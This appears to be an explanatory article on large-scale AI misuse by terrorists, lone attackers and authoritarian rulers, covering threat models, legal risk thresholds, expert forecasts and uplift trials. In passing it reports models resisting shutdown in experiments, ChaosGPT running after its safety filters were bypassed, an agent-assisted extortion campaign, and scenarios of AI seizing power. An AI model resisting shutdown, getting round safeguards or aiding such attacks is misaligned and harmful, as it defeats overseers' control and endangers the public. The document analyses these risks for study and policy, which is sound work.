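# Large-scale misuse of advanced AI: systems spread across many services, terrorists and despots

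## Who could misuse advanced AI, and what a threat model is

Large-scale misuse of advanced AI is the deliberate use of a highly capable AI system to kill or subjugate very many people, or to disable services on which a society depends. Researchers mostly consider two kinds of scenario. In one, a terrorist group or a single attacker uses AI to make up for skills they lack, such as how to make a biological weapon or break into a power grid's computers. In the other, a ruler uses AI to watch, persuade and coerce a population with far fewer human helpers than earlier dictators needed. Both are more serious if one AI system runs in many services, because whoever controls or subverts it can reach all of them. Neither scenario has fully happened yet. Recorded misuse has been smaller in scale, such as fraud, faked media, hacking and the tracking of dissidents, and much of the debate is about how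 far one can extrapolate from these to the large cases.

### Threat models

A threat model describes who might do harm, by what means, against what, and what obstacles they face. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains how Google DeepMind builds one. Analysts ask what the AI system can do, what an attacker would do with that ability, and which kinds of attacker might try. They use the answers to write realistic descriptions of the most plausible routes to harm and the damage to expect. Testers then identify the abilities a route depends on and measure how well the model performs tasks that require them. The threat has to be specific for this to work. Testers can check, at least with a harmless stand-in, whether a biology student with an ordinary account gets past a laboratory step that used to stop such people, but "AI could help terrorists"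 is too vague to test.

The scheme that many security analysts start from appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), the work of a think tank that atomic scientists founded in 1945:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat = Intent × Capability

Threat covers the people who might attack, what they want and what they can do. Vulnerability means the weak points they could exploit in software, infrastructure or institutions. Consequence is the harm that follows, which depends on both the initial damage and how far it spreads. The federation's example is NotPetya, a malicious program that spread by itself across connected networks and caused disruption far beyond its original target. Polio is the opposite case, since vaccination made populations much less vulnerable and the risk fell steeply, though the virus still exists.

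Because the terms multiply, a change in one can outweigh a change in another. To use invented numbers, if AI made ten times as many people capable of a certain attack while better software halved the share of attempts that succeed, the risk would rise fivefold. If nobody wanted to carry out the attack, the risk would be zero whatever the other terms were. The federation warns against taking the arithmetic literally, because the terms are not independent. Attackers adapt to what defenders do, so securing half of the weak targets may cut the risk by much less than half.

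The federation has no separate term for access. One is worth adding for AI, because the capability is in a product that someone else built and often still controls. A person who cannot hack gains some of that skill by opening an account. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) identify a malicious person's motives, incentives and access as the things to change to prevent misuse. Of these, an AI company can directly control only access.

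### Misuse, accident and loss of control

AI can also do harm without a malicious user, and such cases need different remedies. Shah and colleagues sort the cases mainly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. Misuse requires a person with bad intent, such as a hacker who uses an AI to help attack critical infrastructure. If an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance, the resulting blackout is an accident, since nobody intended harm. The AI system itself might also work against the intentions of the people in charge of it, which researchers call misalignment. They call it loss of control when nobody has a clear way to regain command of the system. The Federation of American Scientists mentions controlled experiments in which models with broad goals resisted shutdown. Critics reply that the set-ups were artificial and may have invited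 the behaviour.

Definitions of misuse vary. Shah and colleagues count only harm that goes against the developer's wishes. That definition suits a company concerned about its customers, but it excludes misuse by the company's own leaders and by a government that commissions a model for repression. To cover despots, the definition must include any harm that a person intentionally causes using an AI that follows instructions. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* uses a still broader definition, which covers any catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions, including wars and the slow decay of institutions, but classes an AI takeover as an "accident". An estimate of "misuse risk" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

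Some cases involve both misuse and loss of control. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes ChaosGPT, which appeared a month after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. An open-source project bypassed the model's safety filters and set it to work autonomously with the instruction to "destroy humanity". It compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets, but got no further. If it had been more capable, releasing it would have been misuse, and what it went on to do by itself would have been loss of control.

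An AI that reliably follows its user's goals is less likely to turn on people, but it is also more useful to a terrorist or a despot. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques, meaning methods for making an AI follow the goals its makers or users intend, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. The paper adds that alignment techniques could, in principle, avoid this.

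Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue more generally that asking only about misuse and accident captures just the last link in a chain of causes. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. A threat model can miss causes of this kind if it covers only the attacker and not why a dangerous tool was available.

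### Models, weights and access

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusts during training. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey to which over 100 independent experts contributed. But copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model.

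A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and customers use it over the internet, so the provider can monitor what they do, refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Nobody can recall it after that, users can remove its protections more easily, and the developer cannot see how they use it. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a series of expert surveys, estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

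Safeguards are the training, filters, monitoring and account rules meant to stop harmful use. A developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, run a second program that scores conversations for signs of harm, and reserve the riskiest abilities for vetted customers. In the tests that the 2025 update summarises, sophisticated attackers still got past the safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

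An agent is an AI system that uses tools and accounts to take actions over many steps with little supervision. A person must carry out a chatbot's advice, but an agent can do some of the work itself, which matters a good deal when an attacker has few people to help.

By late 2026 the leading models can write and debug software, analyse scientific and technical material, generate realistic synthetic media and help users plan work that takes many steps. The Federation of American Scientists listed these abilities in May and cautioned that performance is uneven and depends on the setting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that models had matched subject experts on PhD-level science questions by the end of 2025, and that in one competition an agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The larger change since then is in how attackers use the models. Anthropic, which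 develops the Claude models, describes a move "from assistant to orchestrator" in hacking in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its account of operations it had shut down. In November the Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

### The actors

Criminals account for much of the recorded misuse, but most of them want money, and a catastrophe would earn them little. Four other kinds of actor matter more for large-scale harm, and their strengths and weaknesses differ across the terms of the security scheme.

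Lone attackers are potentially numerous but individually weak. They are limited mostly by a lack of skill, and an AI might supply that skill. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when many people have a dangerous tool, it takes only one to cause devastation. The outcome then depends on the most reckless person with access, even if nearly everyone else is harmless.

Terrorist groups also have organisation, money and a shared purpose. In March 1995, members of the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands more, most of them not severely. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the cult aimed to bring about the end of the world. So some organised groups do intend to kill without limit, and Aum Shinrikyo fell short of its aim because it lacked the capability.

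An authoritarian government is one whose rulers cannot lose power in free elections and face no independent courts. It already has staff, money and authority over the companies on its territory. Its most likely victims are the people it rules, but historically it has needed many of them to serve as informers, censors and police. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to weaken that dependence, because a small group could collect and act on information about everyone without needing millions of people willing to help. Such governments can also work through others, which a list of separate actors will miss. The Federation of American Scientists describes state-backed proxies, private contractors and volunteer networks, which have long been used in hacking and let a state deny its part.

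Officials and company leaders in free countries are the least obvious people who could misuse advanced AI. A head of government who does not intend to leave office, or a chief executive with political ambitions, may have better access to the strongest models than any terrorist, possibly without the safeguards that apply to ordinary customers. The obstacles they face are judges, voters, legislators, and colleagues who refuse to cooperate, so the vulnerability lies more in institutions than in software.

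Hendrycks and colleagues call misuse by governments and corporations "top-down" and misuse by citizens "bottom-up", and they warn that guarding against bottom-up misuse could make top-down misuse easier. Fear of terrorists may lead governments to adopt intense surveillance and keep AI in the hands of a trusted few, and a would-be tyrant needs much the same conditions.

*Catastrophic AI misuse*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, considers it less likely that terrorists or rogue states will have AI able to create new weapons of mass destruction, because large companies and governments such as those of the United States and China will probably control it. However, attackers might trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, steal one, or use an open-weight one. The argument gives some reason to doubt the bottom-up scenarios, though the open-weight exception is large because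 open-weight models lag the strongest ones by less than a year. It doesn't count against the top-down scenarios, which are about misuse by the officials and executives who would control the strongest systems.

### From forecast to documented cases

In February 2017 researchers met at the University of Oxford to discuss how people might use AI maliciously. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) set out the results in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They divided the field into digital security (hacking and fraud), physical security (drones and other machines) and political security (surveillance and propaganda). They thought the political dangers were greatest in authoritarian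 states.

Their central mechanism is a trade-off between how many people an attack reaches and how well it is tailored to each one. A fraudster can send one crude message to a million people, or study a single victim and write something convincing. The second method works better but takes too much skilled labour to use on a large scale. If software does the research and the writing, the fraudster can send convincing messages to many people. The same reasoning applies to any attack limited by skilled labour. Brundage and colleagues added that AI could also affect intent, since people who expect to stay anonymous and never have to see their victims may be more willing to attack.

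The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes hypothetical attacks that are serious but limited. In one, a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb kills a finance minister. In another, extortion software infects hundreds of millions of devices. The report largely excludes AI that outperforms humans at everything.

Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues considered more severe harms. Their chapter on malicious use covers engineered pandemics, the deliberate release of AI agents with dangerous goals, mass persuasion, and a concentration of power that might become permanent. In the story that illustrates it, an extremist group obtains a leaked biological model and millions die. The chapter's evidence consists of historical attacks, the falling cost of biotechnology, and a few laboratory demonstrations. This evidence makes the danger plausible, but it could not show that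 anyone was close to causing it.

In a 2023 survey that 80,000 Hours cites, 73% of the AI researchers who answered were substantially or extremely concerned about AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The same share were that concerned about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. The question did not separate how likely respondents thought an outcome was from how bad they thought it would be, so the figures cannot be read as probabilities.

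The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that by the end of 2025, criminal groups and state-associated attackers were actively using general-purpose AI in their operations. Several developers also released models with extra safeguards that year because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic described operations it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These involved hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission). Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. Some had built systems to identify and monitor dissidents.

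All three of the domains from 2018 now have real cases, but the collection has limits. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and says they are not typical. A provider can also see only what happens on its own service, so it can't see misuse of open-weight models elsewhere. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the operations involved the company's most capable class of models. The safeguards on those models may have worked, or fewer attackers may simply have tried to use those models.

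Large-scale terrorism using AI is still only a forecast. However, AI developers and the risk-assessment teams of government institutes in Britain and the United States now consider a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack a credible concern, according to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center. The paper ends with nine testable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

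## What separates large-scale misuse from the misuse seen today

Large-scale misuse would differ from the misuse recorded so far in more than the number of victims. A criminal can extort one hospital, but shutting down every hospital in a country would take more work than one person can do. The shutdown would also hit everywhere at once, and no payment or backup would bring back the patients who died. Six dimensions cover most of the difference: how many people suffer and how badly, how many kinds of task the AI performs, how much human skill it replaces, how much it does without human help, whether the harms happen at the same time, and whether anyone can undo them.

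### The six dimensions

A measure of the scale of misuse has to include both the number of victims and the severity of the harm. Ten deaths are worse than ten thousand people each losing $100. Severity also has to include loss of liberty, because otherwise a dictatorship that rules without bloodshed would count as harmless.

The range of tasks an AI performs is different from how much skill it replaces. An AI that translates, formats and files documents for a team of expert hackers performs many tasks but replaces little scarce skill. One that solves a single hard laboratory problem for a novice may replace years of training. Autonomy matters because it reduces how much of the attacker's time each attack takes. If a person has to approve every step, the attacker's working day limits how many attacks can run at once. An agent that works alone for hours removes much of that limit.

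The fifth dimension is whether harms strike together. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 1,000 hospitals and each has a 1% chance per year of being shut by an attack. If the attacks are independent, about ten hospitals close in an average year, and more than 30 almost never close in the same year. Now suppose all the hospitals depend on one system and there is a 1% chance per year that someone subverts it. The average is still ten closures a year, but in 99 years out of 100 none close, and in the remaining year all 1,000 close together, with no neighbouring hospital to take the patients.

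Some losses are harder to reverse than others. A bank can refund a stolen payment, but nobody can recall a contagious disease once it has spread widely, and people who have lost every means of removing their rulers may not get one back. European law already treats permanent harm as more serious. According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, companies have two days to report that a model has caused serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, compared with five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

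Severity and reversibility measure the harm itself, while range, skill and autonomy measure how much of the work the AI did. An AI can run a petty fraud from start to finish or make one small contribution to a massacre, so its share of the work doesn't indicate how great the harm is. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a different set of seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether a human or an AI brings it about, and whether the causes are linear or involve feedback loops. None of the seven measures the size or permanence of the harm, because the paper starts from risks already classed as catastrophic, meaning harm on the order of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order.

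### Thresholds in law and company policy

California has the most exact legal figure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

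- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must also arise from "a single incident" in which the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or engages "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The act excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that anyone could find in much the same form outside an AI model.

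California's AI safety law defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The law's heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk, fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that there are roughly five to eight such developers.

Under these conditions, the definition would not cover a truck bombing that kills 200 people, even if an AI helped a terrorist plan it. The toll is four times the legal threshold, but a truck bomb is not on the list of weapons and a human directed the attack. The definition also does not cover a lethal attack on a power grid by hackers who use AI as an assistant and make the decisions themselves. It even excludes a government's use of a model to find and imprison a million dissidents, because imprisonment is neither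 a serious injury nor a loss of property.

The European Union uses no casualty or money figure. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
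- harmful manipulation of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

Signatories must look for further risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter mentions concentration of power as an example. Each company therefore decides from its own analysis whether to examine bombings or mass surveillance. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, and a foreign government's repression of its own citizens might have none.

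The chapter lists traits that make a risk more likely to count as systemic, and some of them match the six dimensions. They include chain reactions, permanence, and "asymmetric impact", where a few actors cause disproportionate harm. The chapter also lists speed, since a harm may develop faster than anyone can respond.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It deliberately avoids figures and leaves SB 53's definition to separate compliance documents. Its thresholds describe what a model can do for particular people. A model crosses one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and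 then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Another threshold covers new weapons of this kind with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic (2026) revised this second threshold in May to follow the threat more closely.

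Anthropic's policy is broader than SB 53 in one respect. For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that developers show that even insiders with the fullest access, including the chief executive, could not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following it alone. Under the first version of the policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.

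The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework referred to severe harm without a casualty figure. Both concentrated on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research, and Google DeepMind's also had a threshold for harmful manipulation. Neither framework had a threshold for conventional terrorism or government surveillance.

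There are practical reasons for such gaps. A developer can test whether a model helps with virology, but almost any capable model helps somewhat with planning a journey, renting a truck or searching a database of citizens. Refusing all such help would make the product useless. Still, "catastrophic risk" in these documents does not cover every way of doing enormous harm with AI.

### What 272 experts expected

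The choice of threshold also affects how to interpret probability estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale intangible harm such as "authoritarian lock-in".

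The experts on average put the chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks at 21%, and from the centralisation of power at 18%, if governments and companies carried on as they were. If they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the estimates fell to 12% and 11%.

These numbers are high for a five-year period, but there are several reasons to discount them. The experts specialised in AI risks, many had volunteered, and each rated only risks within their own expertise. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which domain experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy did. The weapons and cyberattacks category covered national programmes for autonomous weapons as well as lone attackers, and the power centralisation category included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is much less extreme than despotism.

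The thresholds may matter just as much. SB 53 pairs 50 casualties with $1 billion in losses, or $20 million per person, while the Delphi scale pairs a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. A severe cyberattack could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone. Experts in the study were not asked which threshold they had in mind, so the 21% is not an estimate of the chance that AI will help someone kill a million people.

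### Hard cases

Five cases show where the definition of large-scale misuse holds and where it strains.

| Case | Victims and harm | Tasks the AI performs | Skill it replaces | Acts unaided | Harms strike together | Can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake payment fraud | One firm; money | One | Some | Little | No | Partly |
| 2025 extortion campaign | At least 17 organisations; money, private data | Many | Much | Often, under a human's direction | No | Money yes, leaked data no |
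| Millions of small frauds | Millions of people; money | A few | Little per fraud | Perhaps almost wholly | Usually not | Mostly |
| Surveillance of a whole population | Everyone in a country; liberty | Many | Mostly labour | Largely | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Engineered epidemic | Possibly millions; death | Perhaps one | Perhaps decisive | Perhaps little | Yes | No |

In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes. This was a large theft but clearly not large-scale misuse, because it hit one company and didn't disrupt life in the rest of Hong Kong.

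In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and had threatened to publish it. The AI helped to break into networks, chose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to set the ransom and wrote the threats. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The campaign resembles the large-scale scenarios in range, skill and autonomy, since one person did work that would once have taken a team. The harm was still narrow. If 17 victims had each paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of California's threshold.

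The same method could have done far more damage if the attacker had had a different aim. The criminal wanted money, which victims could pay only if they stayed in business. An attacker who wanted to disable the emergency services would have had no such reason to limit the damage, though destroying many services at once is harder than stealing files from a few. The campaign is therefore good evidence of the methods available to attackers, but only weak evidence that those methods could cause a catastrophe.

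Many small frauds can add up to a large sum without being large-scale misuse. Three million thefts of $400 each come to $1.2 billion, more than California's figure, but they would not normally count as a single incident. A lawyer might argue that they did if one unsupervised agent ran them all, and the act does not define "single incident". The definition of large-scale misuse used here is clearer, because under it the frauds remain narrow unless they disable something that society depends on, for instance by making people afraid to use electronic payments. Saeri and colleagues also had difficulty setting a threshold in dollars. They first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some existing harms already cost more than $10 billion a year.

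Thresholds based on deaths and property damage completely miss surveillance of a whole population, which may kill nobody and damage nothing. Such surveillance still belongs among the large-scale cases if it subjugates people. Some countries have cameras on every street, but also courts that can order them switched off and elections that can remove the government. Surveillance becomes subjugation when the people under it can no longer end it, so reversibility matters more here than the number of cameras.

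In an engineered epidemic, the AI might only answer a handful of questions, after which a human does all the physical work and the disease spreads by itself. So a catastrophe doesn't require an AI that acts autonomously or performs a wide range of tasks, and the size of a harm can't be inferred from the amount of AI involved. Chin classes weapons of this kind as having "internalized" reach, with effects mainly on those directly involved, and as following a linear path from cause to harm. That may suit a chemical release in one building, but it does not suit a contagious disease, most of whose victims would never have been near the attacker.

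### When limited harms combine

So far the test has covered one incident or campaign at a time. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that this may overlook a route to catastrophe through a polycrisis, a set of crises that make one another worse. The argument has three steps. First, AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, wider access to weapons, accidents, unemployment and a concentration of wealth. Second, these harms will interact and do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. Third, the total damage will be large enough to cause or constitute a catastrophe, by which Bales means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

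The argument depends mostly on the claim that harms interact. This could be argued pair by pair, and Bales gives the example of hackers stealing and spreading the knowledge needed to make a weapon. But Bales mainly argues that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with any others. Rising inequality can produce unrest and weaken the state. A run of emergencies can exhaust money, staff and public patience, as COVID-19 at its peaks left Britain's health service with little spare capacity. Wealthy people may be sheltered from the damage and feel little need to act. If disinformation leaves people unable to agree on what is happening, they will struggle to agree on a remedy.

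Bales also warns of feedback loops, in which harm makes a society more vulnerable and the vulnerability brings more harm. A little arithmetic shows why their strength matters so much. Suppose that an initial harm *h* causes a further harm *r* × *h*, which in turn causes *r*² × *h*, and so on. If *r* is less than 1, the total is

*h* + *rh* + *r*²*h* + … = *h* / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the final damage is twice the initial harm, and if *r* is 0.9, it is ten times as great. If *r* is 1 or more, the damage keeps growing until something outside the model stops it. Nobody has measured *r* for a whole society, and it can change. People often respond to a crisis by repairing what failed, which lowers *r*.

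From there, Bales sees three ways to catastrophe. Power may become so concentrated that those who hold it can keep it. People may hand over so many decisions to AI that nobody can steer the result. Or a weakened society may fail to stop AI systems from seizing power for themselves, where a healthy one would have succeeded.

The model's assumptions are fairly modest. At the start no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI pursues its goals without limit. Bales acknowledges that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that reduces other harms, and that AI might strengthen cyber defence more than attack, but deliberately follows only the cases in which things go badly. The paper shows how limited harms could combine but doesn't show that they are likely to, and Bales claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to deserve study.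 Bales also notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results, so the record so far gives the argument limited support.

Even so, the argument weakens any sharp line between narrow and large-scale misuse. The line still works for sorting incidents. The extortion of 17 organisations is narrow, whatever 1,000 such campaigns might do to public services. But the line fails as a guide to what can safely be ignored, so someone also has to track the total harm. A regulator who looked only for the single-incident harm that SB 53 addresses would miss a thousand campaigns that together wore down a country's hospitals.

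A polycrisis also differs from large-scale misuse in intent. Fraudsters, propagandists and employers can together cause a polycrisis without wanting a catastrophe, and many of the harms on Bales's list involve no malice. But a would-be ruler could exploit the disorder and deliberately seize power once the small harms have weakened the obstacles. This is one reason to study despots alongside petty criminals.

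### The argument for worry in five premises

The case for expecting deliberate large-scale harm can be set out in five premises:

1. Some actors want mass harm or total domination.
2. Some of those actors will obtain advanced AI.
3. The AI will supply what had held them back, which is mainly skill for terrorists and willing helpers for despots.
4. Copies of the AI, and its deployment in many services, will multiply the effect.
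5. Defences will not keep the harm small.

The first four premises matter only if they are all true of the same actor. The people who want to kill millions would also need access to a powerful model. Recorded misuse is least informative on this point, because most of the criminals who have the tools want money.

The argument also needs all five premises to be true, so their probabilities multiply. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were, all five would hold with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% each, the figure would be about 3%. A sceptic can therefore weaken the whole argument by casting serious doubt on just one premise. However, there are many possible attackers and many years in which they could try, and a 1% chance of catastrophe per year comes to about 18% over twenty years. Even a small probability may justify considerable precaution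 if the harm would be permanent.

Not every scenario needs all five premises. A lone attacker who wants to start an epidemic needs an AI that makes up for missing skill, and needs public health measures to fail. The fourth premise is unnecessary because the pathogen copies itself, but it becomes essential if the attacker wants to disable a country's power and water supplies, since one person cannot attack hundreds of separate systems by hand. Hacking may also be able to do less harm than a pathogen. 80,000 Hours thinks that even the worst cyberattacks would come nowhere near causing human extinction by themselves, and would be most dangerous as a way to gain access to other weapons.

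The argument about terrorist groups rests on the same premises as the one about lone attackers. A group has more people and money, so it needs less from the AI, but it also has more members who might talk and leaves more purchases and messages for the police to notice. For both kinds of attacker, the third premise is the hardest to establish, and experiments on uplift try to test it.

For an authoritarian government, the first two premises can almost be taken for granted. Its rulers already seek control, and they can buy AI, build it or order a domestic company to provide it. The dispute is over whether AI can replace their human helpers or only make them more productive. The fourth premise is essential, because watching a whole population means running the system in telephones, cameras, banks and offices at once. The fifth also takes on another meaning, because the defences that matter to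 the victims are courts, a free press, the chance to emigrate and officials who refuse orders. An established dictatorship has already removed or weakened many of these.

Officials and executives in free countries are in nearly the reverse position. They clearly have access to advanced AI, but their intentions are hard to know because anyone planning to seize power has good reason to hide it. They too would need AI to replace people who might refuse to help. But the institutions that could stop them still work, so in their case far more depends on the fifth premise and on how quickly those institutions could react to a takeover that needed few human accomplices.

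## How much AI adds to an attacker's abilities

The third premise of the argument for worry, that AI supplies the skill an attacker lacks, is a claim about uplift. Uplift is what an AI adds to a person's chance of success beyond what other available means would give. Measuring it takes two estimates: the person's chance of success with the AI, *p*₁, and the same person's chance with search engines, textbooks, videos and any human help they could find, *p*₀. There are two common ways to compare them:

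Difference = *p*₁ − *p*₀

Ratio = *p*₁ / *p*₀

The ratio between an attacker's chances of success with and without AI can give a very different impression from the difference between them. If AI raises the chance from one in a million to one in 100,000, the ratio is 10, but 1,000 attempts would produce only about 0.009 more successes on average. If AI raises the chance from 40% to 50%, the ratio is only 1.25, but 1,000 attempts would produce 100 more successes on average.

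The difference is therefore the better guide to how many more attacks to expect, but the harm from each attack also matters, since 0.009 extra pandemics might be worse than 100 extra burglaries. Ratios are popular partly because nobody knows *p*₀ for a real biological attack, so researchers measure a ratio on a harmless task and hope it also holds for a real attack.

### Why one hard step matters so much

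Most serious attacks take several steps, and failing at any one of them ruins the attempt. Suppose a task has six steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent, the novice's chance of finishing is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Now suppose an AI raises the chance of success to 90% on three of the steps and leaves the other three unchanged. The chance of finishing becomes 0.9³ × 0.5³, or 9.1%. That is almost six times as high, but the novice would still fail about 91% of the time.

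The steps that AI can't help with limit the novice's overall chance of success. If three such steps each have a 50% chance, the overall chance can't exceed 12.5%, even if the AI makes the other three steps certain. A single very hard step that AI can't help with can set a much lower limit.

| What the AI does | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises three of six steps from 50% to 90% | 1.6% | 9.1% | 5.8 | 7.5 points |
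| Raises five steps from 50% to certainty; the sixth stays at 50% | 1.6% | 50% | 32 | 48 points |
| Raises five steps from 50% to certainty; the sixth stays at 1% | 0.03% | 1% | 32 | 1 point |

The AI gives the same help in the last two rows, and the ratio is 32 in both. But if the sixth step has only a 1% chance of success, as obtaining a tightly controlled material might, nearly every attempt still fails. This limit may not last. Once the other five steps are easy, anything that raises the sixth from 1% to 50% multiplies the overall chance of success by 50, so AI could add little to the danger for years and then suddenly add a great deal.

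These calculations assume one try at each step, but an attacker who notices a failure may be able to try again. With three tries at 50% each, the chance of passing a step is 87.5%, and the chance of finishing all six is 45%. An AI that only saved time or pointed out mistakes could therefore greatly raise the overall chance of success without making any single try more likely to work. Extra tries don't help if the first failure ends in injury or arrest. Real steps are also not independent, since a person who is careless at one is likely to be careless at the next.

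### Novices in a laboratory

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. Even studying how AI would help could breach national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Trials therefore use harmless tasks that call for similar skills.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported what was then the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the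 internet.

Both groups worked through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. The instructions gave only the goal of each one, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, so the trial tested what the models could add without those safeguards. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

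The main measure was whether people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did make more partial progress. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance overall but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. In that model, success at a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests modest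 help from AI but is also consistent with no help.

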